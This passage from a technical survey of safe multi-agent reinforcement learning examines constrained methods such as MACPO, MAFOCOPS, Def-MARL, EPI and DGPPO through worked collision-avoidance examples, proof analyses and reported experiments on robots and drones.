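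Zheng and colleagues also cap the multiplier. A cap limits overshooting, but it can leave the constraint permanently unmet. With a cap of 2, the robots at the crossing would stay at p = 0.25 and collide in 6.25% of attempts, however long they trained.

In the package task, an episode counts as a safe success if the package reaches the goal and keeps its clearance throughout. The table gives percentages of test episodes run after training.

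| Obstacles | Safe success, MAPPO without constraint | Safe success, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Safe success, SafeDiSTL | Clearance kept, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Clearance kept, SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 22.8 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 21.2 | 17.4 |

With one or two obstacles, SafeDiSTL is clearly ahead of MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, its lead in safe success is smaller than the variation between its training runs, and MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the clearance slightly more often. The methods also differ in more than how they divide blame. The MAPPO-Lagrangian agents had separate policies, were penalized for violations at every step and reset their multipliers in every round, whereas the SafeDiSTL agents shared one policy and one multiplier that carried over between rounds. The equal-blame variants in the first section are a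 fairer test of how blame is divided, because they differ from SafeDiSTL in fewer respects.

A second task supports the same conclusion. Four agents had to pass through two gaps without losing their communication links. SafeDiSTL teams arrived with all links intact in 43.9% of episodes, MAPPO-Lagrangian teams in 32.8%, and an equal-blame variant with the same worst-violation cost in 2.6%. Another equal-blame variant, which penalized violations at every step, kept its links in 90% of episodes but reached the goal in only 13%.

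Zheng and colleagues note that the derivatives they take through the simulator may be hard to get for tasks with a lot of physical contact. Estimating them from small changes in the actions is possible but takes many more simulation runs.

### Prices for pairs of agents

Dividing the cost doesn't stop the number of joint actions from growing exponentially, the other problem from the first section. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues address this by splitting the team into every possible pair of agents. For each joint action of a pair, a neural network predicts the future reward and the future constraint reward, which is negative when the two agents collide and zero otherwise. All pairs share one network, even the 45 pairs in a team of ten.

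The agents use the multiplier λ when they choose their actions, adding λ times an action's constraint value to its reward value. In an example from the paper, a pair of agents chooses between action A, with a reward value of 10 and a constraint value of −5, and action B, with 9 and −1. The pair prefers A at λ = 0 but B at λ = 0.5, where the totals are 7.5 for A and 8.5 for B. Each agent belongs to several pairs, so the agents exchange messages about how much each of their possible actions is worth to the different pairs, and settle on a joint action after several rounds. This method is exact if the network of pairs has no loops, but a team of three or more in which everyone is paired with everyone else always has loops.

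During training, each agent adjusts its own multiplier after every episode, and the team acts on the average of these multipliers. After training, the designer can set the multiplier, λ, to any value without retraining. In tests where three agents had to cover three landmarks, values between 0.05 and 1 gave 70 to 82% coverage at 93 to 99% safety. A higher λ was not always safer, because at 5 and above the agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones.

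Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the predicted values converge and that the average multiplier approaches its optimal value. The proof assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, that rewards and costs are sums over pairs of agents, that Slater's condition holds, and that multipliers change more slowly than value estimates. It also assumes that every pair tries each joint action in each of its states infinitely often, so agents have to keep trying the actions that make them collide.

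Their theory also includes a result that the sampling error in the predicted values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n samples. This result does not bound the number of collisions the agents have while collecting those samples.

The experiments also depart from the theory in two ways. First, the constraint values describe a policy that ignores the constraint from the next step onwards, so, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues concede, the convergence guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy the agents execute. Second, the experiments set the collision limit to zero. No policy can have fewer than zero collisions, so Slater's condition fails and the multiplier can only rise, a problem discussed in "Constraints that must hold at every moment".

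### Accepting violations early in training

Some designers accept the violations that make a Lagrange multiplier rise. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) combines an ordinary multiplier with warnings between agents. Each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. If the risk is high enough, it posts a short message summarizing its position, its intention and whether it will yield, which other agents can read before they act. Patel and Truong observed violations early in training, while the agents were still learning to predict hazards and coordinate. They state that the method aims for safe final policies, not violation-free training.

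One paper compared Co2PO with MAPPO-Lagrangian by testing policies at intervals during training, on four tasks in which several agents jointly control a simulated robot under a cost budget of 25 per episode. Average cost peaked at 126 to 154 for Co2PO, depending on the task, and at 3 or 4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. (The paper's summary table gives an average peak of 231 for Co2PO, which doesn't fit the values for each task.) Between 29 and 45% of Co2PO's test episodes exceeded the budget, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Co2PO took 1.6 to 2.8 million steps to first meet the budget, but its best policies within the budget earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. The tests were run without the random exploration used in training, so violations during training episodes may have been worse.

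The multiplier settings may explain part of this result. Co2PO's multiplier started at 0.1 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's at 0.78, and a lower starting value permits more violations before the multiplier reaches the necessary level. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier was probably too high, since its average cost ended at about 1.5, although the budget allowed 25 and unconstrained agents had costs in the hundreds. With the right multiplier, the cost should have settled close to the budget. But the step size for MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier was only 0.00001, so it may have barely moved from its starting value. Some of MAPPO-Lagrangian's lower reward may therefore come from its settings and not from the method.

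### What the team converges to

Even with the right multiplier, agents that update separately can settle on a poor joint policy. Such a policy can be a generalized Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve it by changing only its own behaviour without breaking the shared constraint. This differs from an ordinary Nash equilibrium because, under a shared constraint, what each agent is allowed to do depends on the others.

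Suppose the two robots at the crossing have separate policies and go with probabilities p and q. Exactly one passes with probability p + q − 2pq, and the constraint limits the probability that both go, so pq ≤ 0.01. At p = q = 0.1, one robot passes in 18% of attempts. Either robot could raise that figure by going more often, but this would break the constraint, so the pair is at a generalized Nash equilibrium. Another equilibrium is p = 1 and q = 0, where one robot always goes, the other always waits, and one passes in every attempt. A proof that a team reaches a generalized Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out the worse outcome.

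Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, prove convergence of this kind for constraints that must hold at every step. Their algorithm restricts the actions available in each state instead of using Lagrange multipliers. Each agent has two policies, one for finding where the team can stay safe and one for doing the task. The safety policies share a value function that is negative in any state from which following them would eventually lead to a violation, and zero or positive elsewhere. The agents improve these policies one at a time, which can enlarge the set of states from which the team can remain safe indefinitely. Inside this safe set, the task policies maximise reward using only actions that keep the team there. Outside it, they try to minimise violations.

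The proof covers deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic), a neural-network version for larger problems, only approximates the procedure in the proof. Li and Azizan contrast their approach with MACPO, which limits the expected cost of a whole episode and has no proof of convergence. They report that MADAC earned much higher rewards and had fewer violations than existing methods on safe multi-agent benchmarks.

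Updating one agent at a time can also leave the safe set smaller than it could be. Suppose two cars can avoid a crash only if both brake, and neither car's safety policy currently brakes. Changing one policy alone doesn't prevent the crash, so the algorithm may treat the crash as unavoidable even though braking together would prevent it.

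## Trust-region updates: small steps that stay within a budget

MAPPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty on cost after an agent exceeds its budget. In the same 2021 paper, Gu and colleagues presented MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), which they designed to prevent agents from exceeding their budgets. Before each update, an agent predicts how its expected cost would change and accepts only policies predicted to keep that cost within its budget.

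The predictions come from data that the agents collected with their old policies, so they become less reliable the more the policies change. A trust region limits this change, usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a robot's probability of going rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the divergence is 0.037, so a change ten times as large produces a divergence about 70 times as large.

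MACPO combines two earlier methods. CPO, by Achiam and colleagues (2017), constrains the updates of a single agent. HATRPO, by Kuba and colleagues (2021), applies trust regions to teams but has no constraints.

### Why the reward cannot fall

For agents in any order $i_1,\dots,i_n$, the advantage of a joint action splits exactly into one term per agent:

$$A_\pi(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A^{i_h}_\pi\big(s,\,\mathbf a^{i_{1:h-1}},\,a^{i_h}\big).$$

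Each term is the amount one agent's action adds to the expected reward, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over what the later agents usually do. Suppose both robots at the crossing go with probability 0.1, so one passes in 18% of attempts. If the first robot goes, it passes with probability 0.9, and its term is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the second robot then waits, the reward is 1, so its term is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The two terms add up to 0.82, which is the advantage of the joint action. If the second robot goes as well, its term is −0.9, although going would have scored 0.72 for it too if its action had been evaluated on its own.

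In each round, MACPO updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent maximises a score, which is the average of its own term, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies at any state. Its old policy would score zero, so its best available policy scores at least zero. The sum of the agents' scores is a lower bound on the change in the team's expected return, so that return can't fall.

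### The bound on each agent's cost

For cost, each agent uses a simpler prediction, the surrogate cost $L^i_\pi(\bar\pi^i)$. This is the average cost advantage of agent i's new policy $\bar\pi^i$, calculated as if the team still visited the same states and the other agents still behaved as before. Gu and colleagues bound the error of this prediction as follows, with one cost per agent:

$$J^i(\bar\pi)\;\le\; J^i(\pi)+L^i_\pi(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A^i_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

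The new cost is at most the old cost, plus the surrogate, plus a constant $\nu^i$ times the sum of all agents' policy changes. This constant depends on the discount factor γ and on the largest cost advantage $A^i_C$ that any action of agent i has in any state.

The algorithm keeps the right-hand side within every agent's budget. Each agent must choose a policy that satisfies its own bound and changes only as much as the other agents' bounds permit. Suppose two robots are each 1 below their budgets, and both constants are 1,000. The first robot may then change its policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.001. If it uses 0.0006 and its surrogate cost is zero, the second robot has 0.0004 left.

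If one robot is exactly at its budget, the robots that update before it can't change at all. On its own turn, it can change only in ways that lower its cost. The best policies under a constraint often use the whole budget, so the permitted steps shrink as the team approaches those policies.

Gu and colleagues use these rules to prove that in every iteration, the expected return is at least as high as before and every agent's expected cost is within its budget. This theorem matches the third row of the ranking in the second section, where the budget holds for every policy used in training. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the team reaches a good policy, since it also holds if the team stops improving.

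### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires a starting policy that already meets all the budgets. If one agent starts above its budget, the formula for the permitted change can be negative, and then no policy qualifies. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula relies on a safe current policy, although their pseudocode allows unsafe starts. The theorem also assumes exact advantages for every state and action, which a learner doesn't have at the beginning.

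The budget limits expected discounted cost, so individual collisions can still happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

The constant makes the permitted steps extremely small. For γ = 0.99, it is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage is 1 and an agent is 1 below its budget, all agents' divergences can total only about 0.000025. A robot that goes with probability 0.100 could raise it to 0.102, and then no other agent could change its policy.

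Gu and colleagues' experiments used a radius of 0.0065 per agent on one set of tasks and 0.001 on the other, about 260 and 40 times as large. At 0.0065, the bound would let a single agent's update raise the cost by up to 257. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound does not restrict the update.

The proof of the cost part of the theorem also appears to have a gap. It applies a general trust-region bound to the whole team, and this bound requires advantages that depend on the full joint action. Gu and colleagues use such advantages for reward, but their cost advantage depends only on the agent's own action and averages over the other agents' actions under their old policies.

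Their example of a car that runs a red light shows that the bound leaves out how other agents' changes affect an agent's cost. Suppose car B runs the light in 10% of episodes, and the resulting jam gives car A a cost of 1, whatever A does. Leaving discounting aside, A's expected cost is 0.1. Since A's own actions make no difference, all its cost advantages are zero, and so are its surrogate cost and its constant. The bound therefore implies that A's cost can't rise, however much B changes. But if B starts to run the light in half of all episodes, A's expected cost rises to 0.5.

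If A has some influence over its own cost, the constant is positive, and the KL term covers part of B's effect. The term can still be too small when B changes only slightly, because A's cost rises in proportion to the change in B's behaviour, while the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that change. The algorithm permits only slight changes when an agent is close to its budget. Splitting each agent's cost advantage among all agents, as MACPO already does for reward, should fix this. Each agent would then have to predict its effect on everyone's costs.

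### The algorithm that actually runs

With neural networks, nobody can calculate the largest divergence over all states, so Gu and colleagues approximate most parts of the theoretical algorithm.

| Theoretical algorithm | Practical MACPO |
|---|---|
| Exact advantages | Estimates from critics and sampled episodes |
| Largest KL divergence at any state | Average KL divergence over visited states |
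| Permitted change depends on every agent's remaining budget | Fixed radius |
| Old cost + surrogate + KL term must be within the budget | Old cost + surrogate must be within the budget |
| Safe starting policy | Any starting policy, with a recovery step |

To calculate an update, the practical algorithm uses Taylor expansions to approximate reward and cost as linear functions, and the KL divergence as a quadratic function, near the network's current parameters. A computer can solve this simplified problem efficiently. The algorithm then runs a line search, which tries the resulting step and shortens it until the reward improves and the cost is acceptable on the sampled data.

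If the approximation still yields a policy above the budget, the agent takes a recovery step, which lowers its surrogate cost without regard to reward. The practical algorithm therefore has neither of the theorem's guarantees, since expected cost can exceed the budget and a recovery step can reduce the reward. If the estimates are good, costs still tend to fall back soon after exceeding the budget. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MACPO as satisfying its constraints in theory and notes that it requires a lot of computation.

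Agents that share a cost can also exceed the budget together. In the walking-robot experiments, each agent controls some of a robot's joints, and the cost depends on where the robot's body is. Each agent checks its predicted cost against the slack left at the start of the round. If six agents each plan a change that would use up all of this slack, they all pass the check, but their predicted cost increases add up to six times the slack. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm adjusts its reward estimates, but not its cost estimates, for the updates that earlier agents have already made.

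### The experiments of 2021

No public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed at the time, so Gu and colleagues built two. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, agents jointly control a simulated walking robot that must keep away from walls or moving bombs. The Ant robot, for example, incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it falls over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, the agents control robot arms.

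Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore cost: IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which also updates agents in turn. They ran each method with five random seeds. Both safe methods started from unsafe policies but soon reduced their costs to zero or nearly zero and kept them low. The other three exceeded the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's costs fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. Neither safe method earned more than HAPPO on any task.

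These results support MACPO as a practical method, but they don't test its theorem. The runs began above the budget, where the theorem doesn't apply, and the updates were far larger than it permits. Because the agents controlled parts of the same machinery and the costs came from walls, bombs and forbidden areas, the experiments provide little evidence about separate robots that must avoid each other.

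### Simpler and more scalable successors

Zhao, Yang and colleagues presented MAFOCOPS in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (NeurIPS 2023). The method avoids MACPO's computationally intensive second-order calculations. They argue that MACPO's approximations often produce infeasible updates, and that the recovery steps can undo progress and waste samples.

MAFOCOPS first calculates the best new policy as if the agent could set the probability of every action separately. This policy multiplies each action's old probability by

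$$\exp\Big(\frac{A_R-\nu A_C}{\lambda}\Big)$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the action's reward and cost advantages. In this method ν is a price on cost, while λ controls how strongly the policy reacts. For example, a robot drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and driving slowly has −1 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the new probability of driving fast is 88% at a price of 0, 50% at a price of 2 and 12% at a price of 4. In a second step, the algorithm trains the agent's neural network to imitate this ideal policy as closely as it can.

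In practice, Zhao and colleagues set λ by trial and error and adjust ν as a capped Lagrange multiplier, so ν can lag behind changes in the constraint cost. To keep policy changes small, their method ignores sampled states where the policy has already moved too far, and it ends a round of updates early if the average divergence exceeds the trust-region radius.

Its worst-case bound builds on MACPO's, but Zhao and colleagues use a tighter inequality that halves the constant. This allows twice the divergence, which is still only about 0.00005 in the example above. The bound assumes that the current policy is feasible, and its proof has the same gap as MACPO's because it uses the same cost advantage.

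In the walking-robot tasks, Zhao and colleagues set the budget at half the cost that ordinary algorithms had reached after a million steps. MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAFOCOPS all met it, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward across five seeds. MACPO did worse when six agents shared control of one robot, which the researchers attribute to its more complex computation. In simulated robot-hand tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer than the others to become safe. It was also more sensitive to its settings, and the researchers had to choose different ones for each category of walking-robot tasks.

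MACPO and MAFOCOPS rely on critics that see the state of the whole system. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this limits their use in large teams and where communication or computing power is scarce. In their method, Scal-MAPPO-L, each agent uses information only from agents within κ links of it in a network. They bound the error from leaving out the rest and prove that reward improves and constraints hold if the agents update in turn. The version they run uses Lagrange multipliers, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does.

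On the walking-robot benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that performance improved considerably once κ was at least 3, and that it approached or exceeded MAPPO-Lagrangian's in some tasks. One task used an Ant robot with four agents. Agents in a connected network of four are at most three links apart, so κ = 3 should leave out no information there. Larger teams would better test how well local information works.

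SS-MARL, a method from January 2025, also aims at larger teams. It still updates the joint policy under constraints and can handle several at once. Its agents share information through graph neural networks, which apply the same calculation to every agent and every link between agents. The size of the network therefore doesn't depend on the number of agents, so designers can train a small team and transfer its policy to a larger one. However, a trust region limits only the change from one policy to the next in the same environment. If the larger team is more crowded, the cost measured with the small team may be an underestimate, and the policy needs to be checked again.

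### Taking turns completely

One way to avoid simultaneous changes is to let only one agent change its policy while the others keep theirs fixed. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves guarantees for this approach. In a potential game, a single function covers all the agents, and whenever one agent changes its policy, this function changes by the same amount as that agent's own return. In a fully cooperative team, the function is the shared return. Some games with conflicting interests, such as traffic congestion, also have such a function. Costs may depend on the agents' joint action, so the model covers collisions.

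Alatur and colleagues first show that Lagrange multipliers can fail in these games. In their example, two agents independently choose action 1 or action 2. The team earns 3 if both choose action 1, 2 if they choose differently, and 4 if both choose action 2. The last case has a cost of 1, the others have none, and the budget is 0.5. Under the best independent policies, each agent chooses action 2 with 71% probability, which gives an expected reward of 3.09.

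No value of the penalty per unit of cost leads to these policies. When the penalty is below 1, the team does best if both agents always choose action 2, which incurs twice the permitted cost. Above 1, the team does best if both always choose action 1. At exactly 1, the two solutions score the same, so the algorithm may return the unsafe one. Agents that chose between the solutions by flipping a shared coin would earn 3.5 on average and meet the budget exactly, but independent agents have no shared coin. The example confirms the suspicion raised in the previous section.

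Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, starts from a joint policy that meets the budget. In each iteration, every agent works out its best policy within the budget while the others' policies stay fixed. The team then adopts only the change that brings the largest gain. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a set tolerance by changing its policy alone, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the kind described in the previous section. Every joint policy during training meets the budget because only one agent's policy changes at a time and that agent's calculation includes the joint cost.

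If the environment is known, the algorithm needs at most 2nH/ε iterations for n agents, episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and tolerance ε. For example, it needs at most 240 iterations for two agents, six-step episodes, and a tolerance of 0.1.

At the crossing, the result depends on the starting point. If both robots start by always waiting, the first to change can go every time without a collision, and the team reaches the best solution at once. If both start by going with a probability of 0.1, they stay at the worse equilibrium from the previous section. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the best equilibrium.

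In an unknown environment, where the agents have to learn from experience, each agent can use an existing single-agent algorithm for safe exploration on its turn. With high probability, all the policies then meet the expected budget during learning too, which is the guarantee that MACPO's theorem is meant to provide. For this guarantee, Alatur and colleagues assume that the agent whose turn it is can obtain a policy whose cost is at least c below the budget, whatever feasible policies the others follow. This assumption holds at the crossing, because a robot can always wait, but it may not hold for the two cars in the previous section, which both have to brake.

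The number of samples in their bound grows with $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$. For six steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, this factor alone is about 600 trillion. Agents may need far fewer samples in practice, but a bound this large doesn't help predict training time. If a simulator can sample from any state on request, the corresponding factor is $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$, where ζ is a similar margin. With the same numbers, that is about 170 billion.

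Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm with two agents on a grid of 16 cells, where the expected number of collisions had to stay below 0.1 per episode. The agents started with no collisions and ended with a collision probability of about 0.1. Under one solution to the multiplier version of the problem, the agents collided in every episode. The agents knew in advance how the grid worked, so the experiment tested the turn-taking but not the safe exploration.

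Complete turn-taking also requires coordination, because the agents must agree on whose turn it is and wait while one of them learns. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proves that agents can also reach an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium by learning independently.

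## Constraints that must hold at every moment

A designer who wants no collisions could set the budget of a multiplier or trust-region method to zero, because a cost that is never negative averages zero only if it is always zero. Both kinds of method perform poorly with a zero budget, so several newer methods drop the budget and work directly with a state-wise constraint.

### Why a zero budget makes the multiplier run away

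With a budget of zero, the measured cost can't be below the budget, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) add in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that policy updates get larger as the multiplier grows, which makes training unstable.

At the crossing, a shared policy rules out collisions only if both robots always wait. If the step size is 1 and the robots respond at once to each change in the multiplier, the multiplier reaches about 12 after 1,000 updates and 142 after a million, and is still rising. Collisions fall from 0.5% of attempts to 0.005% but never reach zero, while the share of attempts in which one robot passes drops from 13% to 1.4%. If the multiplier overshoots, it also can't come back down as it did in the earlier example with slowly adapting robots, because cautious updates no longer lower it.

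The theoretical version of MACPO gets stuck instead, because every safe policy is then exactly at its budget, where the algorithm's rules don't allow any agent to change its policy.

One workaround is to keep the multiplier near its starting value, so that it works like a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code does this with a step size of 0.0000001. In their tests, a starting value of 1 led to frequent violations, and a starting value of 5 gave safe agents that did their tasks poorly. They then raised the step size to 0.003, the smallest value at which the agents didn't ignore the constraint, and training became unstable.

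### The worst moment instead of the total

A state-wise constraint needs a measure that one bad moment can decide. Let h(x) be a number that is positive when the state x is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. If two robots must stay at least 1 metre apart, h can be 1 minus their distance. The worst value along the future trajectory is then

$$V^h(x_\tau)=\max_{k\ge\tau}h(x_k).$$

The table compares it with two sums for three short trajectories.

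| Distances in metres | Sum of h | Sum of violations only | Maximum of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 | −5.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3, 2, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5 | −4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 2.5 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The plain sum is negative for all three, because the moments when the robots are far apart cancel the breach. The sum of violations detects the breach, but it is zero for every safe trajectory, whether the robots pass with 20 centimetres to spare or with 2. The maximum has the right sign in each row, and for the safe trajectory it gives the remaining clearance. But it ignores duration, as SafeDiSTL's penalty for the worst violation does, so it ranks a short breach of 20 centimetres as worse than a longer one of 10.

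A critic can learn this maximum much as it learns a return, because the worst value from now on is the larger of the current $h$ and the worst value from the next step on. In the second trajectory, $V^h$ is already 0.2 at the first step, when the robots are still 3 metres apart, so the agents can learn to avoid the breach well before it happens.

### The epigraph form, step by step

The learner must minimise a task cost J(π) subject to $V^h(\pi)\le 0$. In the papers in this section, J is the reward with its sign reversed and is separate from the safety costs of earlier sections. The problem can be rewritten without a multiplier in three steps.

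1. Add a variable z that bounds the task cost, and minimise z subject to $V^h(\pi)\le 0$ and $J(\pi)\le z$. The lowest possible z equals the lowest task cost of any safe policy.
2. Merge the two conditions. Both hold exactly when the larger of $V^h(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)-z$ is at most zero.
3. Separate the policy from z. Some policy meets the merged condition for a given z exactly when the best policy for that z does, which gives

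$$\min_z\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\max\{V^h(\pi),\;J(\pi)-z\}\le 0.$$

This is the epigraph form, named after the set of points on or above a function's graph. The inner problem is to learn a policy π without constraints, and the outer problem is to find a single number.

Suppose a robot can choose between a wide detour (J = 10, $V^h$ = −0.5), a narrow passage (J = 7, $V^h$ = −0.1) and a straight line that clips another robot's path (J = 5, $V^h$ = 0.3). The table shows the larger of the two terms for each route.

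| z | Detour | Narrow passage | Straight line | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | Detour |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | Narrow passage |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | Straight line |

The smallest z whose best score is at most zero is 7, and it gives the safe route with the lowest cost. The robot is overcautious if z is too high and chooses an unsafe route if z is too low.

The formula subtracts z rather than multiplying by it, so a large z doesn't inflate the policy updates. This form also solves the cosine example from the first section, where no penalty coefficient works. With z = cos(π/6), the larger of sin x − 0.5 and cos x − z is smallest at x = π/6.

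The epigraph form has uses beyond collision avoidance. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let agents explore without losing task performance. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) applies it to control shared by a human and a robot.

### Def-MARL: train together, choose z alone

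Def-MARL, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2025, extends a single-agent method by So and Fan (2023) to teams. Each training episode starts with a random state and a random z, and every agent's policy takes z as an additional input. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the task cost just incurred from z. If z starts at 7 and the first step has a task cost of 2, 5 remains for the rest of the episode. A central critic estimates the team's future task cost, while each agent's $V^h$ uses only information available to that agent. The algorithm updates the policies with PPO's clipped rule, based on the larger of the two terms.

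After training, the agents can't check the condition on task cost because they no longer have the central critic, but Zhang and colleagues prove that they don't need to. Each agent finds the smallest z at which its own $V^h$ is at most zero, and the team then uses the largest of these, which comes from the agent that needs the most caution. The proof assumes that the agents have exact value functions and that no two values of z lead to the same task cost. In the experiments, each agent used its own z without sharing it, which had little effect on safety or task cost.

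The learned $V^h$ contains errors, so the designers add a buffer. They shift h to at least 0.5 in unsafe states and at most −0.5 in safe ones, and they require the predicted value to be below a threshold. In a task where three agents spread out along a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe with a threshold of 0, 98.6% with −0.4 and 100% with −0.5. The task cost rose from 0.102 with a threshold of 0 to 0.127 with −0.5.

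Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks with the same settings, using three training runs per task and 32 starting positions. In the six navigation tasks, 97.9 to 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole episode. Fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian matched either Def-MARL's safety or its task performance, depending on their settings, but not both. In a corridor task, weak penalties led the team to leave one agent behind, and strong ones made the agents abandon the goals. MAPPO-Lagrangian remained unstable when it used the maximum over time as its constraint value. This value can be negative, which should allow the multiplier to fall, but the multiplier kept rising in all the runs shown.

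A safety rate of 98% still falls short of "never collide". The rate is the share of agents that stay safe, so with three agents it means a violation in 2 to 6% of episodes. A policy trained with 8 agents kept 99.5% of 512 agents safe at the same density, an average of two or three unsafe agents per episode.

Part of the gap may come from how the critic learns. It fits $V^h$ by least squares, so where similar observations lead to different futures, it predicts their average. If the worst value is 0.5 in a tenth of these futures and −0.5 in the rest, the prediction is −0.4, which just passes the threshold used in the experiments. The critic can therefore reintroduce averaging even though the constraint itself rules it out. Zhang and colleagues say their framework doesn't consider noise, disturbances or communication delays.

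They also flew finished policies on small Crazyflie drones and compared the results with those of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a known model of the drones. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without coming too close. Each method had 16 flights per task.

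| Result | Def-MARL | Central planner | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: flights that succeeded | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Inspection: flights without a violation | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |
| Inspection: average time steps without sight of the target | 86 | 206 | 251 |

The central planner reached a success rate of 87.5% in the corridor once the researchers assigned a goal to each drone, as they had for the separate planners. Def-MARL needed no assignment, and seven drones using it also succeeded in all nine of their flights. The separate planners' violations were breaches of a safety radius larger than the drones, not physical crashes. Sixteen flawless flights are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

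### A physics-informed critic for continuous time

Def-MARL assumes that agents act at fixed intervals. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, published at ICLR 2026, presents a version called EPI for irregular intervals. In continuous time, the step-by-step rule for the value becomes a differential equation that links the value's slopes to the agents' motion. EPI's critic is a physics-informed neural network, trained with a penalty for violating this equation.

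Such networks approximate smooth functions well but jumps poorly, and a collision penalty creates jumps. Of two nearly identical starting points, one may lead just past an obstacle and the other into it, so their values differ by the whole penalty. The worst violation differs only slightly between them, so the epigraph form suits this kind of critic. In a test with two masses on springs, where the exact solution was available, EPI closely matched it. A version with a penalty instead of the epigraph form was so far off that the chart shows its values divided by 20.

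The critic has one network for the future task cost and another for the worst future constraint value. It minimises three errors:

- the residual, which measures how far the combined value breaks the differential equation;
- the difference between the predicted value and the outcome of a simulated trajectory;
- the inconsistency of the value's slopes from one step to the next.

Removing either of the last two made performance much worse. Removing the residual had little effect, so the explicit physics term seems to matter less than readers might expect from the method's name.

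EPI also moves the search for z into training. If the critic predicts that the agents will stay safe starting from a given state, the smallest valid z is the predicted task cost, and the agents learn to lower that cost. If it predicts a violation, no z is valid, so the algorithm uses the highest z in its range, which makes the agents learn to reduce the violation. The finished policies don't take z as an input, so the agents don't need to search for it when they act.

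In the paper's charts for navigation and walking-robot tasks, EPI has the lowest or nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every scenario. It was compared with methods including MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and an epigraph method similar to Def-MARL, which often got stuck. The paper attributes this to the random z, which adds noise to training. The tests used continuous-time adaptations of all the competing methods, so they provide little evidence about how Def-MARL performs at fixed intervals. EPI tolerated slight random disturbances, but stronger ones led to unstable or failed policies.

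### DGPPO: learning a barrier function with the policy

The worst future value can also serve as a control barrier function. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) base their method, DGPPO, on this in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Let the margin M be $-V^h$, the smallest clearance the current policy would keep at any future moment. While the team follows that policy, M can't shrink, because the smallest clearance over the rest of a trajectory can't be lower than the smallest over the whole trajectory.

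A barrier function can shrink by only a limited share per step. DGPPO sets this limit at 30%, so a margin of 1 metre may fall to 0.7 metres and then to 0.49, but never below zero. The current policy meets this condition from every state where M is not negative. Other policies may also meet it while reducing the margin, which leaves room to improve at the task. The algorithm estimates M for the current policy, improves the policy under this condition, and then estimates M again.

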